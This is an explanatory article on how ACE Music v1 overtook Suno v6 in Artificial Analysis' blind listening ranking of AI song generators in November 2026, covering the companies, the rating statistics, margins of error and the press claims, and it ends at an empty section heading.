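# How ACE Music v1 overtook Suno v6 in blind listening tests in November 2026

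## The two song generators and the companies behind them

In November 2026 ACE Music v1, an AI model from the Chinese company ACE, took first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking of AI music with vocals, with 1160 points. Suno v6, the flagship model of the American company Suno, dropped to second with 1144. Artificial Analysis is an independent company that tests AI models. Its music ranking is based on blind votes, in which a listener hears two tracks from the same prompt and picks one without knowing which model made which.

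Both models are song generators, which turn a text prompt, plus lyrics if the user has any, into a finished recording, with singing if the user wants it. The prompt can be very short. In *登顶全球第一* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), a reviewer gave ACE Music a prompt that asked for little more than a funk track with slap bass about a satisfying day off. The model has to supply the rest, including the words, the tune, the singer's voice and the mix.

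Under Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, each model receives a prompt without lyrics and must return a track of about three minutes with lyrics it has written. Outside the benchmark, users can also give ACE Music a hummed tune, a few notes on a keyboard, a picture or a video, according to *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), an article from the technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A custom mode lets users write the lyrics and set the melody and chords.

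### Audio and notes

A song generator outputs audio. At 44.1 kHz, the sample rate that Artificial Analysis uses, a recording consists of 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second, or nearly eight million per channel for a three-minute song before compression. Each measurement combines voice, bass and drums, and nothing in the file marks where notes start and stop, so a user who dislikes a single note in the second chorus can't just open the file and move it. Software can try to separate the instruments in a mix or work out the notes from a recording, but the results may need correcting by hand.

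The alternative is to store the notes. A MIDI file holds music as note events (pitch, start, length, loudness) and contains no sound. A real or virtual instrument has to play it, so the same file can sound like a violin or a trumpet. The user can change a note by changing a number. A lead sheet also stores notes. It is a short score that gives a song's melody, chords, key, metre and sections but not its full arrangement, so two bands can play from the same lead sheet and sound very different.

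ACE's older software, ACE Studio, contains both kinds of music. Walden (2026) reviewed it for the magazine Sound on Sound in *ACE Studio 2*. The user lays out a MIDI part, attaches lyrics to the notes and picks a voice, and the program sings the line. The user can move a wrong note and have the line sung again. ACE Studio can also generate a whole song from a prompt, but the vocal arrives as audio, already inside the mix, and the user can't edit it in the same way. Walden wanted the generator to deliver its vocal as MIDI instead.

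One way around the problem is to have the model write a score first and then generate audio that follows it. ACE says ACE Music v1 does this and calls the method Symbolic CoT. YuE2, a separate model with published weights from the research group M-A-P, also writes melody, rhythm and chords as an editable score before it produces the song (*YuE2*, 2026). ACE Studio is one of the YuE2 project's partners.

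### ACE, from virtual singers to whole songs

ACE is the trading name of 时域科技 (Timedomain), a company founded in 2018. DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜* points out that it worked on AI singing from the beginning, with software that performed the MIDI notes and lyrics a user supplied. It therefore had about seven years' experience of turning notes and lyrics into singing before it started on a model for whole songs.

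The founder and chief executive is Guo Jing (郭靖), listed as Joe Guo on the product-launch site Product Hunt. 祝 (2026) interviewed him for the Chinese business outlet LatePost in *AI 每天生产 1000 万首新歌，Spotify 等平台最终会消亡*. As a schoolboy, Guo could sing but not arrange. When he asked someone to teach him arranging, he was told that nobody could learn it without musical training from childhood. He believed this for years, until he spent a gap year in Silicon Valley teaching himself English, mathematics and programming, and came to suspect that the tools were the real obstacle. Before ACE, he worked on growth for mobile games such as Fruit Ninja and Angry Birds, according to 硅星人's *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026).

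ACE's first consumer product, in 2019, was a phone app with virtual singers. It drew more than a million users, with about 200,000 a day at its peak. 量子位 writes that unspecified outside pressure forced the team to withdraw the app. 硅星人 does not mention this pressure and says that the team found a clearer need among professional musicians, who wanted to cut the time and cost of production. Both accounts can be true, and 量子位 adds that the users who stayed included professionals already using the app for demos and for reworking vocals.

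The team rebuilt the app for them as ACE Studio, a desktop program. Sales began badly, and at one point daily revenue fell to a few hundred dollars. The team went to trade shows in North America, sought out producers and changed its prices. Version 1 produced only singing. Version 2 added AI instruments, song generation and a timeline for arranging tracks, much like those in studio audio workstations. In March 2026, some months before ACE Music v1 appeared in the ranking, Walden still thought the singing was the program's main attraction and found the songs it generated from text prompts fairly generic.

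By then the business had recovered. In July 2026 Guo told 祝 that ACE Studio had 50,000 to 60,000 paying users, mostly in Europe and North America, and took in nearly $2 million a month. In October 硅星人 reported 100,000 paying users and $2 million a month. The second user count is nearly double the first, but the revenue is almost the same, so the two counts may not measure the same thing.

Guo's decision to train a music model of his own came from watching Suno. He has said that his biggest regret is not starting sooner. He also told 祝 that ACE had little choice: a company that makes video tools can plug in other people's models as they improve, but in music the owners of the good models did not offer access to them, and he saw no mature open one. ACE began work on a music foundation model, meaning a large general model on which it could build its products, in March 2025. A first version went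 live in ACE Studio that December, and Guo credits it with multiplying revenue within four or five months. (Chinese press reports say that ACE needed 18 months to overtake Suno. From March 2025 to November 2026 is 20.)

Guo runs the company with two co-founders. Conger Sheng (盛聪尔), the chief product officer, was one of the youngest songwriters ever to sign with Warner Music China, and Zhao Wenxiao (赵文骁), the chief technology officer, specializes in speech synthesis. The chief scientist, Ruibin Yuan, has played lead guitar in a band and is probably the best known of the four among researchers. He led work on MERT, which learns general-purpose representations of recorded music; ChatMusician, a language model that reads and writes scores as text; and YuE, the open song generator that came before YuE2. ChatMusician and YuE2 both use a language model to write scores, which is also the idea behind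 Symbolic CoT.

On 4 September 2026, 第一财经's *AI音乐公司ACE完成近4000万美元新一轮融资* (2026) reported that ACE had raised nearly $40 million from CCV, Shunwei Capital, Alphaist and a large, unnamed strategic investor. The money is for research on music models, a bigger international team and Miya, a new mass-market product. Miya, which was still in closed testing in October, can use the name of an X account to generate a song that makes fun of its owner. In July, when the round was close to completion, 祝 put the total for it and the previous round at nearly $50 million, so the previous round must have been small, perhaps $10 million.

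### ACE Music, ACE Studio and ACE-Step

The names are easy to mix up, partly because the company has used several of them for itself. For instance, 祝 calls the whole company ACE Studio.

| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| ACE | The company, 时域科技 or Timedomain |
| ACE Music | A website, acemusic.ai, where anyone can generate songs |
| ACE Music v1 | The model that took first place in the vocal ranking |
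| ACE Studio | A desktop program for musicians, with singing from MIDI notes and lyrics |
| ACE-Step V1 and 1.5 | Open models that anyone can download and run |

ACE-Step is the most likely source of error. ComfyUI Wiki's *ACE-Step V1* lists the first version as a joint release of ACE Studio and StepFun, a Chinese AI company, in May 2025, with 3.5 billion parameters and a permissive open-source licence. ACE says it began work on a foundation model in March, only two months earlier. Either the joint project moved very fast or the March date refers to something narrower, such as ACE's own in-house effort. The second version followed in February 2026. *ACE-Step 1.5* (2026) describes a model that handles lyrics in more than 50 languages and can make cover versions, redo part of a song or extract single tracks from a mix.

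The installation notes for ACE-Step 1.5 direct people who don't want to install anything to acemusic.ai, where ACE now offers ACE Music. Anyone who downloads ACE-Step 1.5 because of the November result is getting a different model from the one tested. In October, 硅星人 called the company's in-house model ACEx. It is unclear whether ACE Music v1 is ACEx under a new name or its successor.

ACE Music gives users 20 free credits a day, enough for up to ten songs, and each request returns two songs to choose from. Downloads and commercial use require the Creator plan, which costs $9.90 a month, or $7.90 a month with annual billing, and covers up to 500 songs a month. Suno's terms are very similar. *Start making music for free*, a Suno price list from before v6, also includes ten free songs a day, and lists a plan with up to 500 songs a month for $8 a month with annual billing. Suno says subscribers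 save $24 by paying yearly, which implies a price of $10 with monthly billing. Both of ACE's prices are therefore ten cents lower, unless Suno changed its own when v6 came out. A subscriber who used the whole allowance on an annual plan would pay about 1.6 cents a song with either company.

### Suno and the v6 family

Suno released its product in December 2023 and did more than any other company to make song generators popular. It has always aimed at people who want to generate a song from a one-sentence prompt. In a Product Hunt discussion of ACE Studio, Harlan Young called it "more like an editor" and Suno "more like a generator". Guo instead distinguishes between serious and casual use, and expects the two kinds of product to converge. They are already converging, since Suno sells its own music workstation, Suno Studio, and ACE Music is a song generator like Suno's.

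Suno released the v6 models on 9 September 2026. *Introducing v6*, by Suno's co-founder and chief executive (Shulman, 2026), presented three of them. The flagship, v6, is for subscribers to the paid Pro and Premier plans. Suno recommends it to people who know what they want, because its results are the most precise and consistent. The same subscribers can use v6-wild, which is less predictable by design and meant for finding ideas to refine in v6. The third, v6-mini, is faster and is the only one open to users who don't pay.

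All three v6 models accept text, audio, images and video. Users can also edit a song in plain language, such as by asking for a gospel choir in the chorus or replacing one word of the lyrics, and keep the rest of it. Suno developed the family with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, and is retiring its older models as v6 rolls out.

On 3 November, before ACE arrived, Artificial Analysis' vocal ranking, *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, had Suno's paid model, v6, in first place and its free model, v6-mini, in second. The third model, v6-wild, was not in the ranking.

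Suno was also the model to beat because of its size. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, more than 100 million people have used Suno, over 2 million pay for it, and its annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February 2026. Its users make more than 7 million songs a day, according to 网易. In June investors valued the company at $5.4 billion, a figure DoNews mistakenly reports as money raised. ACE Studio's revenue in the spring of 2026 ran at nearly $20 million a year, roughly a fifteenth of Suno's.

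The Chinese coverage goes further and says that Suno's newest flagship had never lost first place in any Artificial Analysis music ranking. This is wrong for instrumental music. A version of Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* from before v6 has Mureka V9, a rival song generator, ahead of Suno V5.5, then Suno's best, though the gap was small enough to be chance. The claim may still hold for songs with vocals. ACE did not take first place in the instrumental ranking in November, when DoNews reported that Suno v6 had kept it.

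### When ACE Music v1 appeared

ACE Music v1 entered the vocal ranking between 3 November 2026, when it was not yet listed, and 11 November, when Artificial Analysis announced the result on X. 网易 links to that post, whose ID, which X bases on the time of posting, gives 02:06 UTC on 11 November. Suno v6 was by then two months old, not a little over one month as 网易 reports.

The model's release date is harder to determine. Artificial Analysis lists a model only after the model has received a minimum number of votes, so its evaluators must have been listening to songs from ACE Music v1 for some time before it was ranked. By 15 November the public could try it at acemusic.ai, where 量子位 tested it.

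## How the blind listening ranking works

The vocal ranking that ACE Music v1 leads is formally called AA-Music-Vocal v1.1. Artificial Analysis never compares a song with vocals to one without. Each model has to write its own lyrics, so models that need the user to supply them can't take part.

### From prompt to finished pair

The prompts come from a curated set that covers a range of styles. Artificial Analysis also adds some user prompts, 25 to 200 characters long, after reviewing them. Every prompt has one genre tag, such as pop, hip-hop or jazz and blues, and a genre gets its own ranking once it has enough votes. The genre rankings help someone who only wants to make electronic music, for example, but they are much less precise than the overall ranking. If the votes were split evenly across ten genres, the margin of error within each would be about three times as wide.

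Each model makes one track per prompt, as close to three minutes as possible. If the model accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices during generation, the seed is always 42. One track per prompt is a fair test of what a model typically produces, but people don't use song generators this way. On ACE Music, a user who likes neither of the two songs offered can ask for more, so a model that alternates between excellent and poor songs could be more useful in practice than its rating suggests.

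Listeners who compare two recordings quickly often think the louder one sounds better. Artificial Analysis therefore adjusts every track towards −16 LUFS, a unit of perceived loudness, measured over the whole track. It changes the volume by a fixed amount throughout each track, without compression or equalization, so the quiet and loud parts keep their proportions. A boost can't raise a track's highest peak above −1 dB, just below the point where digital audio starts to clip. For example, a track that measures −20 LUFS with peaks at −3 dB needs a 4 dB boost but can get only 2 dB, so it stays 2 dB quieter than a track that reaches the target. This limit is most likely to disadvantage songs with sharp peaks, though the effect is probably small.

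Every track is then converted to a 320 kbps MP3 without artwork or any data that would identify the provider. Evaluators compare two tracks blind and can vote after hearing ten seconds of each.

Artificial Analysis describes no option for a tie or for rejecting both songs, so an evaluator who can't decide presumably has to guess, and guesses pull the result towards 50–50. A slight preference also counts as much as a strong one. Because every vote is a comparison, a high rating means that listeners prefer a model's songs to other models' songs, but they might not choose to listen to any of them.

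### From votes to ratings

Artificial Analysis ranks music models with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each competitor a single strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, A should win *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the votes between them, so a competitor with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three votes out of four. Ranking by percentage of wins would be unfair, because a music model that happened to face weak opponents would look strong.

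An Elo score, named after a chess rating system, puts the same strength on a logarithmic scale, on which 400 extra points normally mean ten times the strength. With R_A and R_B for the two scores, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose listeners prefer A to B in 60 out of 100 votes. The odds in A's favor are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. The votes determine only the gap, so A and B could be rated 1070 and 1000, or 570 and 500.

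| Gap in points | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

On 3 November, only 180 points separated the top and bottom models in the vocal ranking, according to Artificial Analysis. Melodia v3, in last place, should therefore win about 26% of its votes against the leader.

With more than two models, a program searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. It uses all the votes at once, so it can estimate the rating gap between two models that listeners have rarely compared directly. If A gets 60% of the votes against B, and B gets 60% against C, the gaps add up to 141 points and A should get 69% against C.

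Listeners' preferences don't have to follow this rule. Suppose each pair gets 100 votes and listeners split evenly between A and C. No three ratings fit all the results. The best compromise puts A about 23 points above B and B about 23 above C, which implies that A beats B 53% of the time, even though listeners preferred A 60% of the time. This might happen with songs if the three models were good at different things.

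Pooling the votes from all pairs of models makes the ratings much more precise. The 13 models in the ranking on 3 November had between 3,037 and 3,337 samples each. If a sample is one appearance in a vote, that makes about 20,800 votes, or roughly 270 for each possible pair. On their own, 270 votes between two models would give a margin of error of about 40 points in either direction. With all the votes combined, the published margin is 18 points.

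### The anchor, the interval and the Range column

The votes determine only the gaps between scores, so one model has to serve as the anchor. In the vocal ranking, this is MiniMax Music 3.0, which is fixed at 1000 points. A model with 1100 points is expected to win 64% of votes against it. The older instrumental ranking from Artificial Analysis used Lyria 2 as its anchor, so scores from the two rankings can't be compared. For example, Lyria 3 Pro's scores of 1102 there and 1048 in the vocal ranking don't show that it is better at instrumental music.

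Each of the other models has a 95% interval, the range of ratings compatible with the votes so far. On 3 November the interval extended 18 points above and below the model's rating for all 12 of them. Halving the interval takes about four times as many votes.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed its statistical method, and each model's interval now includes the uncertainty in every other model's rating. This is sensible because a model's rating depends on how it did against the others, so uncertainty about their strengths makes its own rating uncertain too.

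The change also affected the Range column, which gives the places a model might actually hold. Artificial Analysis now calculates it by simulating the full leaderboard. It gives few details, but such a simulation normally draws many sets of plausible ratings, sorts each set and records each model's place. Arena, the company behind the language model ranking Chatbot Arena, calculates its own version, the "rank spread", from the best and worst places that all the models' intervals allow.

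The two approaches can disagree. On 3 November the interval of Suno v6-mini, in second place, reached down to 1114, and that of Mureka V9.5, in third, reached up to 1120. Going by the intervals alone, the two could have swapped places. But Mureka V9.5 had a range of just 3, and v6-mini a range of 1–2. For Mureka to be ahead, its true rating would have to be near the top of its interval and v6-mini's near the bottom, and both together are unlikely. (The genre rankings still use ranges based on the intervals.)

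The intervals may still be too narrow. Artificial Analysis says in its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes the same rating method, that it treats every vote as independent, although votes from the same evaluator or prompt may be correlated. This very likely applies to music as well. A rough calculation with about 3,200 independent votes per model gives a margin of 17 points, so the published margin of 18 includes almost no allowance for other sources of error, such as correlated votes.

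Votes on the same prompt may be correlated because a model has only one track for each prompt. If the singer mangles a word, everyone who gets that track may hear the mistake. If 3,000 votes were spread over 300 prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between votes on the same prompt, the usual correction would widen the margin of error from 18 points to about 25. The real effect could be smaller or larger, but it is hard to estimate because Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the number of music prompts.

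### Ten seconds of a three-minute song

Artificial Analysis says the listening requirement is meant to make votes reflect the overall audio rather than a first impression. Ten seconds seems too short for that, since it is only about an eighteenth of the track, and in many songs the singer hasn't come in yet. A song with a soft opening may be at a further disadvantage because the loudness adjustment applies to the whole track, so the opening stays soft.

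Evaluators can listen for longer, and perhaps most do, but no listening times have been published. The ranking is therefore weak evidence on whether a song holds together, with a chorus that comes back when it should, a second verse that adds something and an ending that works. If writing a score first mainly helps with these things, many voters may never hear the benefit.

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) provides some evidence on how well a track's opening represents the whole, though the evidence comes from an automatic judge rather than human listeners. The judge scored the first 10 seconds and the first two minutes of the same recordings. The correlation between the two scores was 0.95 for recordings shorter than 30 seconds and 0.68 for those longer than two minutes. This suggests that the opening is still a useful guide to a long track, but much less so than to a short one.

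Each vote covers the lyrics, vocals, melody and sound quality together. Other listening tests separate some of these. For *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), a method for training music generators on preferences, listeners gave an overall preference and then judged audio quality, musicality and fit to the prompt separately. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), on another song generator, describes an internal test in which every song has fixed lyrics. It warns against treating its results and the arena's as direct replications of each other.

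Judging everything together makes sense for people who type in one sentence and want a finished song. It is less helpful to songwriters who bring their own lyrics, because part of a model's rating could come from words they would never use.

### Who votes

Anyone can vote on the website, but only votes from what the company calls "validated private evaluators" count towards the ratings. This restriction is fairly new. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Music Arena Leaderboard* still presented the ranking as based on crowdsourced preferences and asked voters to listen for only five seconds.

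Using a closed panel instead of public voting makes the ranking much harder to manipulate. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed, in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, that an attacker could change that leaderboard's ranking with roughly a thousand votes. The attacker first learned to recognize which model had written a reply, with more than 95% accuracy. Song generators may also be recognizable by their voices or mixes, especially to the staff of the company that made them.

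The drawback is that Artificial Analysis doesn't publish how many people judge the music, where they live, which languages they speak or what they normally listen to. It publishes more about its other benchmarks. For images, it screens evaluators beforehand and randomizes which output appears on the left. According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, about one video comparison in five is a quality check with a strong consensus answer, and the company discards every vote from a session that fails. It also asks people who judge video with sound to wear headphones.

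The music panel may well work the same way, but the company hasn't said so. The most important missing information is probably about language, because a panel of English speakers hearing English songs would be a poor guide to how well ACE Music or Suno sings in Chinese.

### Independence

Artificial Analysis says it takes no money from providers for a listing or a favourable result. Its co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said on the Latent Space podcast that "no one pays to be on the website" (*Artificial Analysis*, 2026). The interviewer, Shawn Wang, is on Artificial Analysis's published list of backers. The company earns its money from business subscriptions and from private benchmarking, including for companies that build AI. It also offers "launch support" to model labs.

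A company in the public ranking could also be a paying customer of Artificial Analysis. There is no sign that this has influenced any music rating, and Artificial Analysis's business depends on people trusting its numbers. Private tests could also skew the ranking by letting a company try several versions of a model and release whichever does best. Critics accused Chatbot Arena of allowing large gains of this kind. Arena, which has an interest in the answer, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It is not publicly known whether ACE or Suno has paid for private testing.

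Companies could also submit a better model for testing than the one they sell. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that his team guards against this by registering accounts under other names and repeating the tests. He was talking about intelligence and speed benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the team does this for music.

### The academic Music Arena

Artificial Analysis calls its voting site the Music Arena. An unrelated academic project has the same name but an almost opposite design. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where users enter any prompt and two models generate music on the spot. The site delivers both tracks together so that users can't identify a model by its speed. After listening to at least four seconds of each, users can choose A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and add comments. The code is open, and the team, which has funding from Sony AI,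 planned to release the data every month.

People who write their own prompts know what they wanted, which gives them an advantage over a panel that judges other people's prompts. But Kim and colleagues expect their users to be mostly Americans and AI enthusiasts.

The Music Arena paper also includes the full record of one vote, which shows the voter's listening time and comments as well as their choice. The vote compared two Celtic punk songs about the Music Arena itself, one by ACE-Step and one by Riffusion. ACE-Step needs to be given lyrics, so the site had GPT-4o, a language model, write them. The voter played about 49 of the 192 seconds of Riffusion's song and chose it because they thought the music was much better. They also commented that its style wasn't quite right and that they liked the lyrics of ACE-Step's song.

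The academic project is much smaller. *TuneJury* (2026), an automatic judge of music, drew on a pool of 3,060 pairs, and *APEX* (2026), which predicts how popular a song will be, used 1,259 votes with a clear winner from four months of data. But outsiders can check these votes for hidden problems, which they can't do with Artificial Analysis's 20,800 votes. For example, *TuneJury* reports that its judge gave high scores to songs with vocals, and that Suno and Udio dominated the pairs with lyrics. The judge may have learned that people like those two companies' models, regardless of how good the singing is.

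## The November 2026 result and what a 16-point lead means

On 3 November 2026, about a week before ACE Music v1 took first place, Suno v6 led the vocal ranking with 1144 points, followed by v6-mini with 1132 and Mureka V9.5 with 1102. The fourth-place model was almost 40 points behind Mureka. ACE then entered the ranking in first place with 1160 points, while Suno v6's rating was still 1144.

The table adds ACE to the ranking that Artificial Analysis published on 3 November. Press reports gave new scores only for ACE and Suno v6, so the other scores may have moved slightly since. The last column is the share of votes that ACE should win against each model, calculated from the gap in points. (Lyria is Google's song generator, and Eleven Music comes from the voice company ElevenLabs.)

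| Model | Score | Range on 3 November | Samples | ACE's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE Music v1 | 1160 | not yet listed | not yet listed | – |
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1–2 | 3,037 | 52.3% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1–2 | 3,151 | 54.0% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 3 | 3,107 | 58.3% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 4–5 | 3,097 | 63.6% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 4–6 | 3,164 | 65.2% |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 4–6 | 3,158 | 65.6% |
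| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 7–9 | 3,220 | 69.6% |
| Eleven Music v2 | 1002 | 7–12 | 3,259 | 71.3% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 (anchor) | 1000 | 7–12 | 3,299 | 71.5% |
| Eleven Music | 999 | 8–12 | 3,214 | 71.6% |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 998 | 8–12 | 3,206 | 71.8% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 990 | 9–12 | 3,337 | 72.7% |
| Melodia v3 | 964 | 13 | 3,293 | 75.6% |

量子位 and DoNews both report ACE's score without its interval, number of votes or range. A newly listed model may have far fewer votes than the others, which would make its rating less certain.

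### How big the lead is

A share of 52.3% means that out of 44 votes, ACE should win 23 and Suno v6 21. Most people wouldn't notice a difference this small from their own listening. If someone compared ten pairs of songs, ACE would win the majority about 43% of the time, Suno would win it about 32% of the time, and otherwise they would tie.

The real preference could be somewhat stronger, since some votes may be guesses. If half of them were, ACE's share of the other half would be 54.6%, which is still close to even.

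ACE's 16-point lead over Suno is about the size of the gain from a modest update. In the same ranking, Suno's paid model was 12 points ahead of its free one, ElevenLabs gained 14 points between v2 and v2.5 of Eleven Music, and Mureka gained 39 between V9 and V9.5. Suno's next release could easily reverse the lead.

Artificial Analysis announces new leaders even when the gaps are small. Its *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) reported that an Alibaba model had taken first place in its text-to-speech ranking with 1219 points, give or take 16. Only 24 points separated the top five models, and the announcement called the competition "tighter than ever". First place in such an announcement means the highest score, but the lead may be smaller than the margin of error.

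### Could the lead be chance?

ACE's rating of 1160 lies just inside Suno v6's 3 November interval of 1126 to 1162. The two are close, but this comparison doesn't settle whether ACE is ahead, because it leaves out the uncertainty in ACE's own rating. Settling that requires the margin of error on the gap between the two ratings.

If ACE's interval were also 18 points either way, and the errors in the two ratings were independent, the margin of error on the lead would be √(18² + 18²), or about 25 points. The lead would then be 16 ± 25, which ranges from a 9-point lead for Suno to a 41-point lead for ACE.

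This is too pessimistic because the errors aren't independent. Both models have the same anchor, MiniMax Music 3.0. If lucky votes make MiniMax Music 3.0 look 10 points stronger than it is, ACE and Suno v6 both come out 10 points too low, but the gap between them stays the same. The square-root formula counts this shared error twice, once for each model.

Each published interval gives the margin on the gap between a model and the anchor. ACE's lead over Suno v6 is the same kind of gap, so if ACE has about as many votes as the others, the margin on its lead should also be about 18 points. The lead is then 16 ± 18, which ranges from Suno being 2 points ahead to ACE being 34 points ahead, where ACE would win 54.9% of the votes.

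The Range column provides a check on this. Mureka V9 had a range of 4–5 on 3 November. It would belong in sixth place only if both Lyria 3.5, 12 points behind it, and Lyria 3 Pro, 15 behind, were really stronger. This should happen in about 2% of simulated leaderboards if the margin on each gap is 18 points, and in about 6% if it is 25. A range that leaves out 2.5% at each end would therefore exclude sixth place with the 18-point margin but include it with the 25-point margin. Artificial Analysis left it out, which fits the smaller margin.

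The 16-point lead looks less solid when converted into votes. Suppose ACE took part in 3,100 votes, spread evenly over the 13 other models. It would be expected to win about 2,060 of them with its rating of 1160, and about 2,000 with Suno v6's rating of 1144, a difference of about 60 votes. Luck can easily shift a total like this by 50 votes in either direction, and Suno's total is just as uncertain.

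The probability that ACE is really ahead depends on facts that Artificial Analysis hasn't published. The next table gives rough estimates for four cases. In each case Suno v6 has about 3,100 votes, and the percentages assume no prior reason to favor either model. The case with correlated votes uses the previous section's example of 300 prompts.

| ACE's votes | Margin on the 16-point lead | Chance that ACE is really ahead |
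|---|---|---|
| 3,100, independent | ±18 | 96% |
| 3,100, correlated (for both models) | ±25 | 90% |
| 1,000, independent | ±26 | 89% |
| 500, independent | ±34 | 82% |

In all four cases, these evaluators probably prefer ACE, but its lead does not exceed the margin of error. The probability that they prefer it seems to be around 90%. In the most favorable case, a simulation of the whole leaderboard would give rank ranges of 1–2 for ACE, 1–3 for Suno v6 and 2–3 for v6-mini, provided the other scores had not changed.

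If the lead stayed at 16 points, about 3,900 independent votes for each model would reduce the margin of error to the size of the lead. For an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 16 points, each model would need about 8,000. But in the example with 300 prompts, the margin of error would never fall below about 18 points, however many people voted, because they would all be judging the same 300 songs from each model. Artificial Analysis would have to add prompts as well as votes.

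Identical models can get different scores by chance. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* discusses a language model that appeared twice in the Chatbot Arena ranking, once with 1069 points and once with 1054. LMArena attributed the 15-point gap to ordinary statistical noise. Chatbot Arena's margins of error were wider than the music ranking's, at up to 27 points, so a 15-point gap would be more unusual in the music ranking.

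### Instrumental music and individual genres

According to DoNews, Suno v6 kept first place in the instrumental ranking with 1148 points. That ranking has its own scale. The article doesn't give an instrumental score for ACE Music v1 or say whether the model was ranked. Artificial Analysis tests a model on instrumental music only if the version it can access lets it turn off the vocals. ACE Music can make instrumental tracks on its website, where 量子位 generated background music for a restaurant, but Artificial Analysis may not have had the same option.

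DoNews points out that ACE won with vocals, where it has the most experience. This may well be part of the explanation, but the ranking can't confirm it because each vote covers the whole song.

The November reports contain no genre results for ACE either. Such results would be useful because 52.3% is an average, and ACE's share could vary widely between genres. If ACE won 60% of the votes in half the genres and about 45% in the other half, its overall lead would be roughly the same, but people who wanted music from the second group would be better off with Suno.

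However, a genre ranking could detect only large differences. In the earlier example of ten equal genres, the margin within each would be about 57 points. For its lead in a genre to exceed that margin, ACE would have to win more than 58% of the votes against Suno v6.

### The claims in the press

Mureka V9 had earlier led Suno V5.5 for instrumental music, although 量子位 and others wrote that no model had ever beaten Suno's newest flagship. Artificial Analysis gave Mureka 1177 ± 17 points and Suno 1171 ± 15. With a 6-point lead, Mureka would be expected to win only 50.9% of votes against Suno, and both models had a rank range of 1–2. Mureka's lead was even less certain than ACE's, but if a higher score counts as a win for ACE, it should count as one for Mureka too.

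It may not have been the first time. besthub.dev's *Why Enterprises Are Switching from Suno to the Homegrown AI Music Platform*, which recommends Mureka to businesses, says that the earlier Mureka V8 ranked ahead of Suno and first overall for both vocal and instrumental music. The instrumental claim is plausible, because without Mureka V9 and Suno V5.5, the older instrumental ranking would have put Mureka V8 first with 1143 points and Suno V5 second with 1137. If the vocal claim were true, 量子位's claim would also be wrong for songs with singing, but a promotional article is weak evidence.

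Suno's product was not yet three years old in November 2026, so DoNews's stronger claim, that Suno had dominated the ranking for three years in a row, cannot be right.

ACE had the highest score among the models tested, but a 网易 headline on 20 November called it number one in the world. The vocal ranking has 14 models, including ACE, if Artificial Analysis made no other changes after 3 November. It did not include Suno's v6-wild, StepAudio 3 Music (fifth in the older instrumental ranking), or any model from Udio, another well-known song generator. Nobody knows how ACE would have done against these.

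The scores don't support the "R.I.P. Suno" post on X that 量子位 quoted. Suno v6 should still win 47.7% of votes against ACE, and based on the 3 November scores, Suno would hold second and third place in the vocal ranking. Suno also kept first place for instrumental music.

DoNews contradicts itself on the role of chance. It says that ACE's win was neither luck nor a fluctuation in the ranking, but near the end it says that the 16-point lead is not clear and that ACE won partly by chance. The figures support chance as an explanation for the order of the top two, since Suno v6 could have stayed first with slightly different votes, but not for ACE's place near the top. ACE is 58 points ahead of Mureka V9.5, which is more than the margin of error even if ACE had only 500 votes.

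## What reviewers heard

The votes show which songs listeners preferred but not why. Reviewers give reasons, and they can also play a song to the end and try odd prompts. They broadly agree that ACE Music v1 produces good vocals but disagree about how well it handles unusual styles.

Jose Antonio Lanz reviewed the model for the news site Decrypt on 11 November 2026, the day Artificial Analysis announced the result. Lanz found more natural vocals and stronger song structure but weaker results in niche genres, and complained about the model's creativity outside pop templates. The ranking can hardly measure song structure because of its ten-second minimum.

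### Three pairs against Suno v6

量子位 compared the two models in its article of 15 November, using one prompt each for math rock (rock whose metre keeps changing), K-pop and roots reggae (the relaxed, bass-heavy Jamaican style of the 1970s). Readers could play both songs in each pair and pick a favourite before reading which model had made each one. ACE had made the first song in the math rock and reggae pairs and the second in the K-pop pair.

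The reviewer hesitated over more than one choice. The reviewer gave the clearest praise to ACE's K-pop song, for its bright female voice, clear diction and smooth breathing. Suno's voices seemed to float, as if under a layer of electronic sound. The article doesn't name a winner for math rock or reggae.

According to 量子位, this game almost reproduces the core of the Artificial Analysis test. That is roughly true for readers, although the article gives no count of their choices. The reviewer's opinion is weaker evidence, because it comes after the answers and the article doesn't say whether the reviewer first listened blind. The reviewer also knew that ACE had just won the ranking, and people who expect one model to sing better may well hear it that way.

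How the reviewer picked the songs also matters. In a later test, the reviewer kept the better of the two songs ACE Music returned each time. Suppose two models are equally good, but one enters the better of two songs and the other enters its only song. A listener's favourite is equally likely to be any of the three, so the first model wins two times out of three. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 120 points, more than seven times ACE's lead over Suno. The article doesn't explain how the reviewer chose the six songs in the pairs. If the reviewer chose both models' songs the same way, neither had this advantage.

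### Tests of ACE Music on its own

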